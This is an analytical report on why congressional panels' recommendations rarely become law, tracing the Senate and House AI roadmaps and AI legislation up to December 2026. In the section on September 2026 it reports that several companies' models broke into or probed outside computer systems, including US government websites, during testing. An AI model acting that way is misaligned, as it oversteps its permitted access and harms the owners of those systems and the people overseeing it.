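A proposal can fail even when there is a larger bill to carry it. Gingrich's leadership team put its plans in the budget bill because Congress had to act on it quickly, but Clinton vetoed the bill. Someone also has to add the proposal to the larger bill and keep it there. The parent committees of the Future of Defense and Financial Services task forces both used the National Defense Authorization Act to carry legislation, but the task forces' main proposals do not appear to have become law.

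The lack of a larger bill to carry a proposal therefore explains when and in what form it passes better than whether it passes. Members usually add proposals to a large bill after the people who could block them have stopped objecting. Having such a bill matters most for small, uncontroversial technical proposals, which could pass easily but would never get floor time on their own.

### The panel ends and control changes

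Recommendations can be expected to fail when nobody stays to promote them or when the panel's party loses control of the chamber. Expiry alone cannot explain why some panels fail, because every temporary panel ends, including the successful ones.

Some evidence suggests that recommendations stall when a panel closes or political control changes. Republicans took over the House in January 2023, just after the Financial Services task forces ended, and the task forces' sponsors lost control of the committee's agenda. The House Modernization panel's successor subcommittee closed more recommendations than the panel itself had. The Solarium Commission tried to prepare for the change of administration by writing a transition book for the incoming Biden team. Suzanne Spaulding, one of the commissioners, told FDD that an administration typically spends months reviewing a commission's report, "at which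 point usually the administration is over". Her commission included executive branch officials, so it could address their objections before publishing.

Ma's count of implemented Solarium recommendations fell sharply in 2025, after another change of administration. A new president can reverse many of the executive decisions that such commissions rely on.

Changes in party control of the House explain other cases poorly. Republicans kept the House after the encryption group reported in 2016, and Democrats kept it after the Future of Defense group reported in 2020, but neither group got a clear result. James Delaney's committee on chemicals in food finished its work before control of the House changed in 1953 and again in 1955. Three laws based largely on its food proposal still followed, partly because Delaney and another member stayed in Congress and kept pushing. Whether a panel's members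 remain in useful positions seems to matter more than whether the panel survives.

### Wording too general to enact

Task force members who disagree can still sign the same report if they keep its recommendations vague. If vagueness causes recommendations to fail, specific ones should become law more often.

The encryption working group is the clearest example of output too vague to become law, because it produced a list of questions that someone would have had to answer before drafting a bill. The Solarium Commission, by contrast, turned 54 of its 82 original recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation, according to FDD. One of its task force leaders said that the recommendations had to be specific enough that people "could potentially disagree with them". The commissioners still looked for consensus and weighed whether a divisive proposal was worth the risk of a dissent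 that critics could use.

Jordan Tama, a political scientist who studies commissions, thinks a panel's influence comes more from agreement among prominent people of both parties than from their expertise. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama 2011) reports that more than two-thirds of the national security panels he studied were unanimous. President Obama's 2010 fiscal commission made detailed proposals on taxes and spending, but only 11 of its 18 members approved them, and Congress did not adopt the plan.

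Being specific can also make a proposal harder to pass. The Future of Defense group did not get the fixed share of the Pentagon's budget it sought, while the supply chain group got the plan it asked for. A vague request can be easier to pass, but Congress can satisfy it with a weak provision.

Vagueness may also be a symptom of disagreement. The encryption group probably wrote general recommendations because the police and the technology companies would not accept the same specific ones, and better drafting would not have changed that. FDD does not report how the Solarium Commission's 54 recommendations with draft text fared compared with the 28 without it. That comparison would be a partial test of whether drafting matters, though an imperfect one, since the staff would naturally have drafted text for proposals that suited legislation.

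### No crisis or outside demand

Congress finds it easier to keep existing law than to change it. If this is why a panel's recommendations fail, the same recommendations should become law when a disaster, scandal or deadline makes it hard for Congress to do nothing.

Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), studied all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He distinguished panels the government created after a disaster or scandal from "agenda commissions", which it created in calmer times to advance a policy. He measured success by whether the government adopted a panel's main proposals, at least in part, within two years, and by interviews in which 209 commissioners, staff and officials rated panels' effects on policy from one to five.

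The median rating was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission had the highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces had the lowest, at 1.33. Panels that the executive branch created after a crisis had about half of their recommendations adopted on average, according to FDD's summary of the study, while panels not prompted by a crisis had about 31 percent adopted. In the statistical tests, panels created by the executive branch also did better than those created by Congress, and panels with narrow mandates did better than those with broad ones. Tama argues that Congress takes longer to set up a panel, so the pressure may have passed by then, and that a narrow subject makes unanimity easier.

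A typical congressional task force on a new technology has none of these advantages. Congress creates it, no disaster has preceded it, and its subject is as broad as the technology itself. The year 2000 panels are an exception, since they had a narrow problem and a fixed deadline.

Tama's study leaves out task forces made up entirely of members of Congress, because he counted a panel as a commission only if it had at least one private citizen. His ratings also rest on few interviews. The median was six per panel, and some panels had only two. Loch Johnson, who worked for one of the commissions, raised this problem in Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a set of reviews with a reply from Tama. A 2000 commission on terrorism scored 3.08 even though the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next year and a half, while Johnson's commission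 scored 2.78 despite what he considered substantial changes behind the scenes.

The political scientist Amy Zegart reached a gloomier conclusion about intelligence panels in the decade before September 2001. Tama replies that she counted recommendations as successful only if the government carried them out, not just adopted them, and that her panels operated when there was no major crisis. The second point supports his argument.

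In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission, led by two former senators, warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. The press barely covered its report, and the new administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the commission's leaders to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. Congress passed a law creating the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. The report had not changed since January 2001. The crisis made the difference, although it also gave the proposal a champion in Lieberman.

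A crisis alone doesn't turn recommendations into law. President Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission after the riots of 1967. Its report, which blamed white racism and embarrassed him, sold more than two million copies, but no significant change in policy followed. A crisis can also create demand for opposing policies. The FBI's fight with Apple after the San Bernardino shooting drew great attention to encryption, but the police and the technology companies wanted opposite things.

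The Solarium Commission may have been fairly typical of panels without a crisis and simply presented its results more favorably. FDD says the government had fully or partly carried out 58 percent of the commission's recommendations within two years. But Ma puts full implementation in 2022 at 30.5 percent, almost exactly the average FDD gives for panels without a crisis.

Investigations of the 9/11 attacks also show that it matters who sits on a panel. The House and Senate intelligence committees investigated first, and their members could not agree on who was to blame or what to do. The 9/11 Commission, whose five Republicans and five Democrats had all left public office, was unanimous, and its work led to a major law. Tama concludes that former officials make better commissioners, and he criticizes the fiscal commission for including twelve sitting members of Congress. The Solarium staff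 thought the opposite, that having sitting subcommittee chairs was "the big difference". Both could be right, because serving members can move a bill when the parties have not taken sides, as on cybersecurity in 2020, but on taxes and spending they bring their parties' dispute onto the panel.

### Opposition from the president or party leaders

Under this explanation, a proposal should fail when the president or the leaders of either chamber oppose it, however well a panel has prepared it. Clinton's vetoes and veto threats stopped the Medicare plan and the schooling provision, though both had the Speaker's support. President Bush rejected the Iraq Study Group's main proposals in 2006, but Barack Obama adopted them in his presidential campaign and later carried them out.

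Opposition in one chamber can be enough to stop a bill. The House passed its climate bill in 2009 and its information-sharing bill in 2012, but the Senate took up neither. House leaders can pass a House task force's bill in their own chamber, but 41 senators can usually block it.

Recommendations sometimes become law despite determined opposition. Bush at first opposed the 9/11 Commission's proposal for a director of national intelligence, as did the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees. Public support overcame their opposition in 2004, although Congress gave the director weaker powers over budgets and staff than the commission had wanted. In January 2021 Congress overrode President Trump's veto of an NDAA that contained 25 of the Solarium Commission's recommendations by Tama's count in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*,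 or 22 by FDD's count. Trump had objected to other parts of the bill.

Opposition explains the prominent failures much better than it explains the lesser-known ones. For example, no one important seems to have fought the recommendations of the House's 1963 committee on government research, but no known law followed. Most panels that produce no law probably meet indifference, which leaves no veto or speech for a researcher to find.

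### Ranking the explanations

| Rank | Explanation | Best evidence for it | Hardest case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No crisis or outside demand | Hart-Rudman proposal, ignored before the attacks and enacted after them | Kerner Commission |
| 2 | Opposition from the president or leaders | Medicare plan of 1995 | 9/11 Commission |
| 3 | No larger bill | Supply chain task force | Y2K laws, which passed alone |
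| 4 | Committees guard jurisdiction | Refusal to create cybersecurity committees | Cybersecurity task force of 2011 |
| 5 | Panel ends or control changes | Solarium losses in 2025 | Food laws of 1954 to 1960 |
| 6 | Wording too general | Encryption working group | Supply chain task force |

The top two factors, demand and opposition, belong together because either can overcome the other. Demand ranks first because it is the only factor supported by systematic data and because it explains the quiet failures. Demand can also bring about the other conditions. After September 2001, for example, congressional leaders found a way around the committees, and the president dropped his objections to a new department.

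The lower half of the ranking is less certain. Jurisdiction might rank higher in a study limited to task forces without a Speaker's backing. General wording ranks last because it often results from disagreement, but it is the only problem a task force can fix by itself.

### Whether enactment is the right test

Enactment was a fair test for Speaker O'Neill's task forces because he gave each one a specific bill to pass, but it is a less fair test for a group that leaders ask only to study a subject. Defenders of task forces say that a count of laws misses most of what the groups do. Sinclair (1981), in *The Speaker's Task Force in the Post-Reform House of Representatives*, described how O'Neill used them to include more members in the party's work. His leadership believed that they helped it build winning coalitions and keep "peace in the family". Sinclair later wrote that junior members in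 particular learned the value of acting together.

Panels can also prepare ideas for later laws. Tama found that most commission recommendations were not new, and he thinks a unanimous bipartisan panel makes an existing idea politically safer. The proposal for a director of national intelligence had been around for decades before the 9/11 Commission adopted it. A panel can contribute in this way to a law passed long after the panel closes, and a count that stops after two years will miss that contribution.

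Critics complain that Congress uses commissions to avoid difficult decisions and then mostly ignores their findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions*. Herbert Hoover wrote in his memoirs that, as president, he had created commissions chiefly to keep gadflies occupied. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, treats commissions as a way for governments to manage blame after critical events, but one they avoid when giving experts authority looks too risky.

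But a leader's motive doesn't determine what a panel will achieve. President Bush created the Robb-Silberman Commission in 2004 mainly to relieve pressure over Iraq's missing weapons. Its report led within about a year to a national security branch in the FBI, which the bureau's director had opposed, and a national security division in the Justice Department. Tama finds it ironic that panels formed to deflect pressure have brought about more reform than those formed to change policy.

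To judge whether a task force helped prepare legislation or postponed it, a researcher could first check which bills were pending when congressional leaders created the task force. If a committee was about to vote on a bill and stopped to wait for the task force's report, that suggests delay. If no bill was pending, the task force had little to postpone. The researcher could then compare the number of committee votes on the subject before, during and after the task force's existence with the number on similar subjects that had no task force.

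Members' later work would also help test whether panels teach members and build coalitions. If they do, those who served should afterwards introduce more bills on the subject than similar colleagues who did not, attract more cosponsors from the other party, and reuse the panel's proposals. If members return to their old subjects and no one cites the report, the claim that the panel educated them is hard to believe. Members who ask to join a technology panel are probably already interested in technology, so the comparison would have to account for their work before joining.

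The evidence from existing cases is mixed. Congress passed both year 2000 liability laws while the Senate's special committee was still sitting, so the committee did not hold up that legislation. The members of the 2011 cybersecurity task force who became committee chairs fit the claim about preparation. The encryption group reported two weeks before its Congress ended, too late for that Congress to pass anything. That timing looks like postponement, but the group also advised Congress not to weaken encryption, and waiting was one way to follow that advice.

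## The Senate and House AI roadmaps: how they were made and what they asked for

In the 118th Congress (2023–25), each chamber set up an informal AI panel of its own members, with no power to receive or report a bill. Four senators ran the Senate panel, which held large private meetings with outside experts. The House panel had 24 members, chosen to cover as many committees as possible.

### The Senate group and its forums

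Chuck Schumer of New York led the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Schumer was majority leader at the time and controlled the Senate's schedule. Heinrich sat on the Appropriations Committee, Rounds on Armed Services and Young on Commerce, all of which handle large parts of AI policy.

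The group began with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified. Between September and December it held nine "AI Insight Forums", open to all senators, with more than 150 outside participants. After an opening session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, safety risks, and national security. Senators moderated while the experts argued with each other, rather than questioning witnesses in public as they do in committee hearings.

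The group held the forums behind closed doors because it wanted an "unvarnished discussion" between people who rarely talked to each other. It published participants' written statements but not what they said in the room. Senators in both parties, including Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Josh Hawley, objected to keeping the public out.

Of the 31 people on the group's list for the opening forum, 18 worked for companies or trade associations, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and another, Bill Gates, had once run a company. Three union presidents also attended, along with civil rights leaders and researchers. Companies had a smaller share of the workforce forum, where four of the 15 participants came from companies and five from unions.

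### The roadmap of May 2024

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group released its 31-page roadmap, *Driving the U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on May 15, 2024. The roadmap's best-known recommendation was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense, "as soon as possible".

The figure came from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. FedScoop reported that spending at this level would have doubled government research and development spending at the time. This must mean AI research, since total federal research spending was already well over $100 billion a year.

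The senators wanted the Appropriations Committee to reach the target through the normal yearly budget. Until then, they wanted it to work with other committees to fill the gap with emergency appropriations, which Congress can exempt from its yearly spending limits. They listed 12 civilian and 12 defense priorities for the emergency money but did not say how much any of them should get.

The group named only one Senate committee, Appropriations. Almost everywhere else, the senators encouraged "the relevant committees" to act, without specifying which ones or setting a deadline. They explained that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee" and that they meant to complement the committees' work. They also asked committees to collaborate and to agree on definitions of key terms.

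### What the Senate group asked for

The roadmap has 85 bulleted recommendations. The table sorts them by what each would do if Congress enacted it, even where the group only asked committees to "consider" it. Recommendations to find out whether a law is needed count as study.

| Kind of recommendation | Number | Share | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New duties or prohibitions for private parties | 8 | 9% | Ban the use of AI for social scoring; make companies take reasonable steps to consider AI's risks to children when they design products |
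| Money or programs | 36 | 42% | Create and fund a national pool of AI research resources; clear the backlog of building maintenance at the government's standards institute |
| Instructions to agencies, or new powers for them | 9 | 11% | Have the government's energy statisticians ask about data centers' power use; have agencies tell small businesses about the AI tools they offer |
| Study or principle | 32 | 38% | Define artificial general intelligence and estimate how likely it is; report on which federal laws affect AI innovation |

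Only the first kind would impose the strongest level of obligation, but for five of its eight proposals, including the ban on social scoring, the group asked committees only to consider legislation. The other three covered sexual images of children and other harmful deepfakes, the data that financial firms use in their AI models, and rules for self-driving vehicles.

Another reader would sort some of the recommendations differently. For example, the group wanted committees to consider a "capabilities-based AI risk regime", meaning rules that depend on what an AI system can do. The table lists this under study because the group did not say whether companies would have to comply. It lists incentives for labeling AI-generated content under programs, though the group also raised the possibility of requirements for online platforms.

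The count leaves out some important proposals that appear in ordinary paragraphs. The group supported a strong federal data privacy law, which would put many duties on companies. It also suggested requirements for high-risk uses of AI "if necessary". Adding both proposals, and treating the two doubtful cases as duties, would raise the number of private duties from eight to 12, still about one in seven.

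### The complaint that it was vague

IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* said the roadmap contained "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" and contrasted this with the European Union, which had just agreed on a broad AI law. The counts largely support its description of the roadmap.

The roadmap is vague mainly about regulation. Its spending proposals name agencies, programs and unfunded accounts, and the senators cited all or part of six pending bills with approval. The parts they cited would have set up research resources, prize competitions, small business loans, data collection and a review of financial regulation. None would have put a new duty on an AI company. On regulation, the senators often left the main choice open. For example, they asked committees to work out when the government should require developers to test a model before releasing it.

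The group replied that it had never meant to replace the committees. It described the roadmap as a list of areas of consensus, "not an exhaustive menu of policy proposals", and said the forums had also revealed disagreements and subjects that needed more work. Schumer added that AI was changing too quickly to regulate easily and that the group had not wanted to rush.

This reasonably explains why there was no single comprehensive bill. It is less convincing as an explanation for the lack of draft text, because a panel can draft legislation and still leave the decision to the committees, as the Cyberspace Solarium Commission did. The AI group had the advantage of including the majority leader, but the committees that received its roadmap had less than eight months, in an election year, to draft and pass bills before that Congress ended.

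### The House task force

In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. They appointed 12 members from each party, drawn from 20 committees. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, was co-chair.

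The members included Bill Foster, who had led the Financial Services Committee's earlier AI task force, and French Hill, who became chair of that committee a few weeks after the new task force finished. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) says the task force was meant to detail the "regulatory standards and congressional actions needed" for AI.

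The task force published its 253-page report on December 17, 2024. Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, quote the task force's own description of the report as having 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* gives 85 recommendations, but the task force's figure is the better one to use.

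The House report covers many of the same topics as the Senate roadmap, including national security, research, privacy, the workforce, copyright and health care. It also has separate chapters on agriculture, energy use, open and closed AI models, and whether federal law should override state AI laws.

The same four kinds of recommendation appear in the House report:

- **Private duties:** Congress should counter the harm from AI-made deepfakes, and the customers who benefit from new power infrastructure should bear most of its cost.
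- **Money or programs:** Congress should invest in AI and science education in schools and keep supporting basic research.
- **Instructions to agencies:** Agencies should tell people when AI plays a role in government functions, and the government's standards institute should develop guidelines for federal AI systems.
- **Study or principle:** Congress should study the rules that already apply to AI in different industries, and it should keep monitoring the risks of open models.

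The House proposals on deepfakes and power costs are vague about who would have to do what. A law against deepfakes, for example, could punish the person who makes one, the company whose software produced it, or the website that hosts it.

The task force's main advice on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, was to study existing rules. Companies and states disagree sharply about preemption, and a study was probably the most that 24 members from both parties could agree on. The 2016 encryption working group handled its main dispute similarly, by listing questions for the next Congress.

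### How fast the House task force wanted Congress to act

In its 2024 report, the House AI task force wrote that it was unreasonable to expect Congress to pass a law that year that would be its "last word" on AI policy, because the technology was new and changing quickly. The task force wanted Congress to pass limited measures as evidence came in and revise them later. *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* (Elkind, 2024) wrongly suggests that the task force told Congress to wait.

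Two of the report's principles follow from this. One was to take an incremental approach, and the other was to identify whether an AI problem is actually new, since existing law may already cover it. Laws against lending discrimination, for example, still apply when a lender uses software to discriminate. The task force therefore preferred "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", as quoted in Elkind's article, in which existing regulators handle AI in their own industries and Congress creates no single AI regulator.

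"We have been very vocal in the belief that something needs to be done," Obernolte said in NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. But the report came out only 17 days before the 118th Congress ended, which left the work to the next Congress, and he said that the task force's own future was unclear.

### Which committees handle AI

Congress divides its work among committees mostly by industry, agency and type of law. Many industries and agencies use AI, so many committees can claim some jurisdiction over it. The table shows the main divisions.

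| Part of AI policy | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection, data privacy and communications | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Research and technical standards | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Copyright, civil rights and criminal law | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Military uses | Armed Services | Armed Services |
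| Export controls on chips and AI models | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Lending, investing and housing | Financial Services | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Federal agencies' own use of AI | Oversight and Government Reform | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Jobs and schools | Education and Workforce | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
| Medical products | Energy and Commerce | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
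| Elections | House Administration | Rules and Administration |
| Yearly funding | Appropriations | Appropriations |

The table lists ten House committees and eight Senate committees, but omits several with smaller claims, such as those for small business and agriculture.

Suppose a House bill requires AI companies to test their most powerful models before release. It also directs the government's standards institute to write the tests, lets people sue a company that skips them, restricts exports of models that fail, and bars agencies from buying untested systems. Energy and Commerce would probably be the primary committee because the main duty falls on companies selling a product. The Science Committee would get the section on the standards institute, Judiciary the lawsuits, Foreign Affairs the exports, and Oversight the purchasing rule, so any of the five chairs could delay the bill.

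The Senate would probably send the whole bill to its Commerce Committee, which makes the start simpler. But the chairs of Judiciary and Banking would still care about the sections on lawsuits and exports, and could object to a quick vote.

The House leaders addressed this problem by putting members from 20 committees in one group, so that people who knew each committee's concerns would negotiate the report together. The Senate group instead invited every senator to its forums and then asked the committees to coordinate. Neither arrangement required committee chairs to hold markups.

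Sponsors can avoid much of the difficulty by writing a narrower bill, as the sponsors of the TikTok bill did in 2024. If the sponsor of the AI testing bill kept only the section telling the standards institute to write tests, the bill would go to the Science Committee alone, but it would no longer require any company to use the tests. The committee system therefore gives sponsors a reason to keep the standards and drop the requirements on companies, even without lobbying by the companies.

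## What became of the AI roadmaps by December 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had passed one stand-alone AI law that puts duties on private companies, and its sponsors probably did not get the idea from either roadmap. Most of the other AI provisions it enacted were instructions to the Pentagon in the annual defense bills. The larger proposals had stalled, including a package written by the two leaders of the House task force.

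Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers a selection of AI bills in the Congress that began in January 2025. On August 3, 2026, it listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That act was one of 27 bills in the section on civil liberties and consumer protection. Another had passed the Senate, and the tracker labeled the remaining 25 "introduced". No other stand-alone AI law is known to have been enacted in the four months since then.

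### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish a sexual image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a notice from the victim. President Trump signed the act on May 19, 2025. The criminal penalties applied immediately, and platforms had a year to set up a removal process. Both the criminal ban and the removal requirement belong to the strongest grade of binding law.

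Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July, and the Senate passed it without objection in early December. House leaders put it into a year-end spending bill that collapsed, so Cruz reintroduced it in the new Congress, where he chaired the Commerce Committee. The Senate passed it again in February 2025. In April the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 49 to 1, and the House passed it 409 to 2. The bill became law 11 months after it was first introduced.

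The Senate group has a weak claim to some credit for the Take It Down Act. It proposed legislation on sexual images of children and other harmful deepfakes in its roadmap, published five weeks before Cruz introduced the bill. But Cruz has traced the bill to Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate made fake nude pictures of her in October 2023. None of the lead sponsors belonged to either panel. The House task force has an even weaker claim, because it published its report after the Senate had first passed the bill.

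The bill also had advantages that most of the roadmaps' proposals lacked. Victims, their parents and Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the president told Congress he wanted to sign it. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted to defend the conduct it punished. Some digital rights groups worried that platforms would delete lawful material to meet the deadline, but they persuaded few members.

### The defense bills

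Congress completed two defense authorization acts after the Senate group published its roadmap. President Biden signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2025 on December 23, 2024, six days after the House task force published its report, so the report can't have influenced the act much. The Senate Armed Services Committee had written its draft in June, a month after the Senate roadmap.

One section of that act requires the Pentagon to report regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Senate group had asked committees to consider whether Congress needed such notifications. Another section is a statement of policy that AI should not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and it creates no enforceable duty.

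The NDAA for fiscal year 2026, signed on December 18, 2025, contained many more AI provisions than the previous year's act. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), written for government contractors, lists 20, nearly three times the previous year's total. That implies seven or eight in the earlier act by the same count. Six of the 20 appeared in neither chamber's draft and entered the bill during the final negotiations.

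Nearly all of the 20 assign duties to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon must write a security policy for its AI systems within 180 days, run pilot programs that use commercial AI in logistics and vehicle maintenance, and create a team to assess the models it buys. It must also set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to study where advanced AI is heading, including possible artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities).

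These provisions affect private companies mainly when they sell to the government. The act restricts the use of certain AI systems, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, at the Pentagon and in its contracts. It also bars the intelligence agencies from contracting with Chinese military companies that work on biotechnology. The act's limits on American investment in Chinese technology, which cover some AI, bind private investors directly, but senators had been trying to pass such limits since 2021, before either AI panel existed.

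The NDAA for fiscal year 2027 is in more trouble than usual. The House passed its version on July 22, 2026, by 219 to 206, largely along party lines. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill would create a Pentagon program to track and fix AI failures and security flaws. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier by 50 to 46. Chuck Schumer, who led the AI working group and is now minority leader, cited the military action against Iran and the bill's overall cost.

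In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. A month later, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Defense News, 2026) reported that members were fighting over the bill's contents. Congress usually finishes the NDAA in December, so the AI provisions may yet become law, but that depends on disputes unrelated to AI.

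### Spending and the Senate target

Progress toward the Senate group's target of $32 billion a year is hard to measure because agencies do not use a single definition when they report AI spending, and the group did not supply one. Even so, Congress clearly fell far short. The National Science Foundation, the main funder of academic computer science, gets around $9 billion a year for all fields of science, so even its whole budget would cover less than a third of the target.

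In January 2026 Congress advanced a package of spending bills for the fiscal year that had begun in October. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the bills largely rejected the deep cuts to science and technology that the Trump administration had proposed. The package still fell well short of the large increase the senators wanted.

Congress also passed nothing like the emergency appropriation the group had suggested as a stopgap. The closest was the reconciliation law of July 2025, which Republicans passed without Democratic votes. It gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI models, less than half of one percent of the group's $32 billion yearly target. The law also provided $450 million for AI and autonomy in shipbuilding and $250 million for AI work at Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer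 networks. The group had listed defense priorities too, but did not count them toward the $32 billion.

### The co-chairs' bill

In April 2026 Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who had led the House task force, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act. MeriTalk describes it as a package of more than 20 bipartisan proposals that build on the task force's 89 recommendations. Leaders of temporary panels seldom introduce such comprehensive legislation afterward.

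The bill's contents show what the two parties could agree on. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has 22 subtitles, each covering one proposal or a few related ones. Three would put duties on private parties by letting people sue over fake intimate images, toughening the law on financial crime and impersonation carried out with AI, and stopping employers from punishing workers who report AI dangers. The other 19 would mostly create programs, fund research and education, or direct agencies. The share that would put duties on private parties, 14 percent, is not much higher than the 9 percent in the Senate roadmap.

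The drafters carefully avoided regulation in the first section, which would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, into law for six years. The center could not regulate companies or require them to share data, and no agency could regulate a company using information that the company had volunteered to the center. The bill authorizes $10 million for the center in fiscal year 2027, about one three-thousandth of what the Senate group wanted for AI each year.

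Several of the proposals are older than the task force, which began in February 2024. Members had introduced the national pool of AI research resources in 2023 and the right to sue over fake intimate images in January 2024. Lieu and Obernolte said they had incorporated colleagues' earlier bills. The package also includes two of the programs that the Senate group had singled out, the research pool and prize competitions, so it would carry out parts of both roadmaps.

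A bill this broad has to get past the chairs of at least five House committees. Combining 20 uncontroversial proposals makes the package look more important, but a delay in any one committee then holds up the rest. The package had not become law by early December. The Senate's passage of the DEFIANCE Act, its bill on suing over intimate images, in January 2026 suggests that parts of the package could still move separately.

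In June 2026 Obernolte tried again, this time with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Other Democrats opposed their draft, the Great American AI Act, even though it had a sponsor from each party. Obernolte has argued that Congress should decide which AI rules belong to the states and which to the federal government. His task force had recommended little more than further study of that question.

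### The fight over state laws

Republican leaders didn't wait for the study. In May 2025, five months after the task force reported, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Critics objected that this could put the whole $42.5 billion program at risk, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposes preemption. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cosponsored a five-year compromise, then turned against it because she feared it would let technology companies keep exploiting children and performers. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

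Supporters tried to add preemption to the fiscal 2026 NDAA that autumn. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for it, as reported in Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. The proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). That made it hard to win support from members who wanted some regulation of AI companies.

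Trump then acted on his own. His executive order of December 11, 2025, set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told agencies to help the Justice Department work against those laws, according to a newsletter from the bank UBS. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so each law stays in force unless a court blocks it. States continued to pass AI laws after the order. In September 2026, California enacted laws that set up a system for certifying independent evaluators of AI and forbid employers to leave firing decisions to AI alone.

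On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for national AI legislation covering child safety, copyright, liability and preemption, and asked for a law by the end of the year. The law firm Proskauer notes that Blackburn released her own 291-page draft at about the same time. With less than a month left in the year, no such law appeared close to passing.

### The alarm of September 2026

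The strongest outside pressure came in September 2026. An Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Several companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside computer systems during testing. For OpenAI, those systems included US government websites. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these events in detail.

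Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Senators from both parties discussed legislation. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills already pending in the House and Senate. Senators tried to fast-track two AI safety bills, but Republican colleagues blocked both.

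*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators also tried to use the defense bill to exempt AI companies from parts of competition law. The exemption would presumably help companies that want to agree on safety limits. That month, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that a coordinated slowdown was illegal.

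On September 29, Trump, who had called the safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six companies. It commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord is not a statute, and Congress had no part in it. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

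### Two enactment rates

The number of recommendations that became law depends heavily on the counting rule. Under a strict rule, a recommendation counts as law only if a statute puts a duty on private parties or agencies and some evidence connects the statute to the roadmap, such as a sponsor who served on the panel or text the panel wrote. Under a loose rule, any later statute on the same point is enough. The table applies both rules to three recommendations from the Senate roadmap.

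| Recommendation | Nearest statute | Does it bind? | Connected to the roadmap? | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
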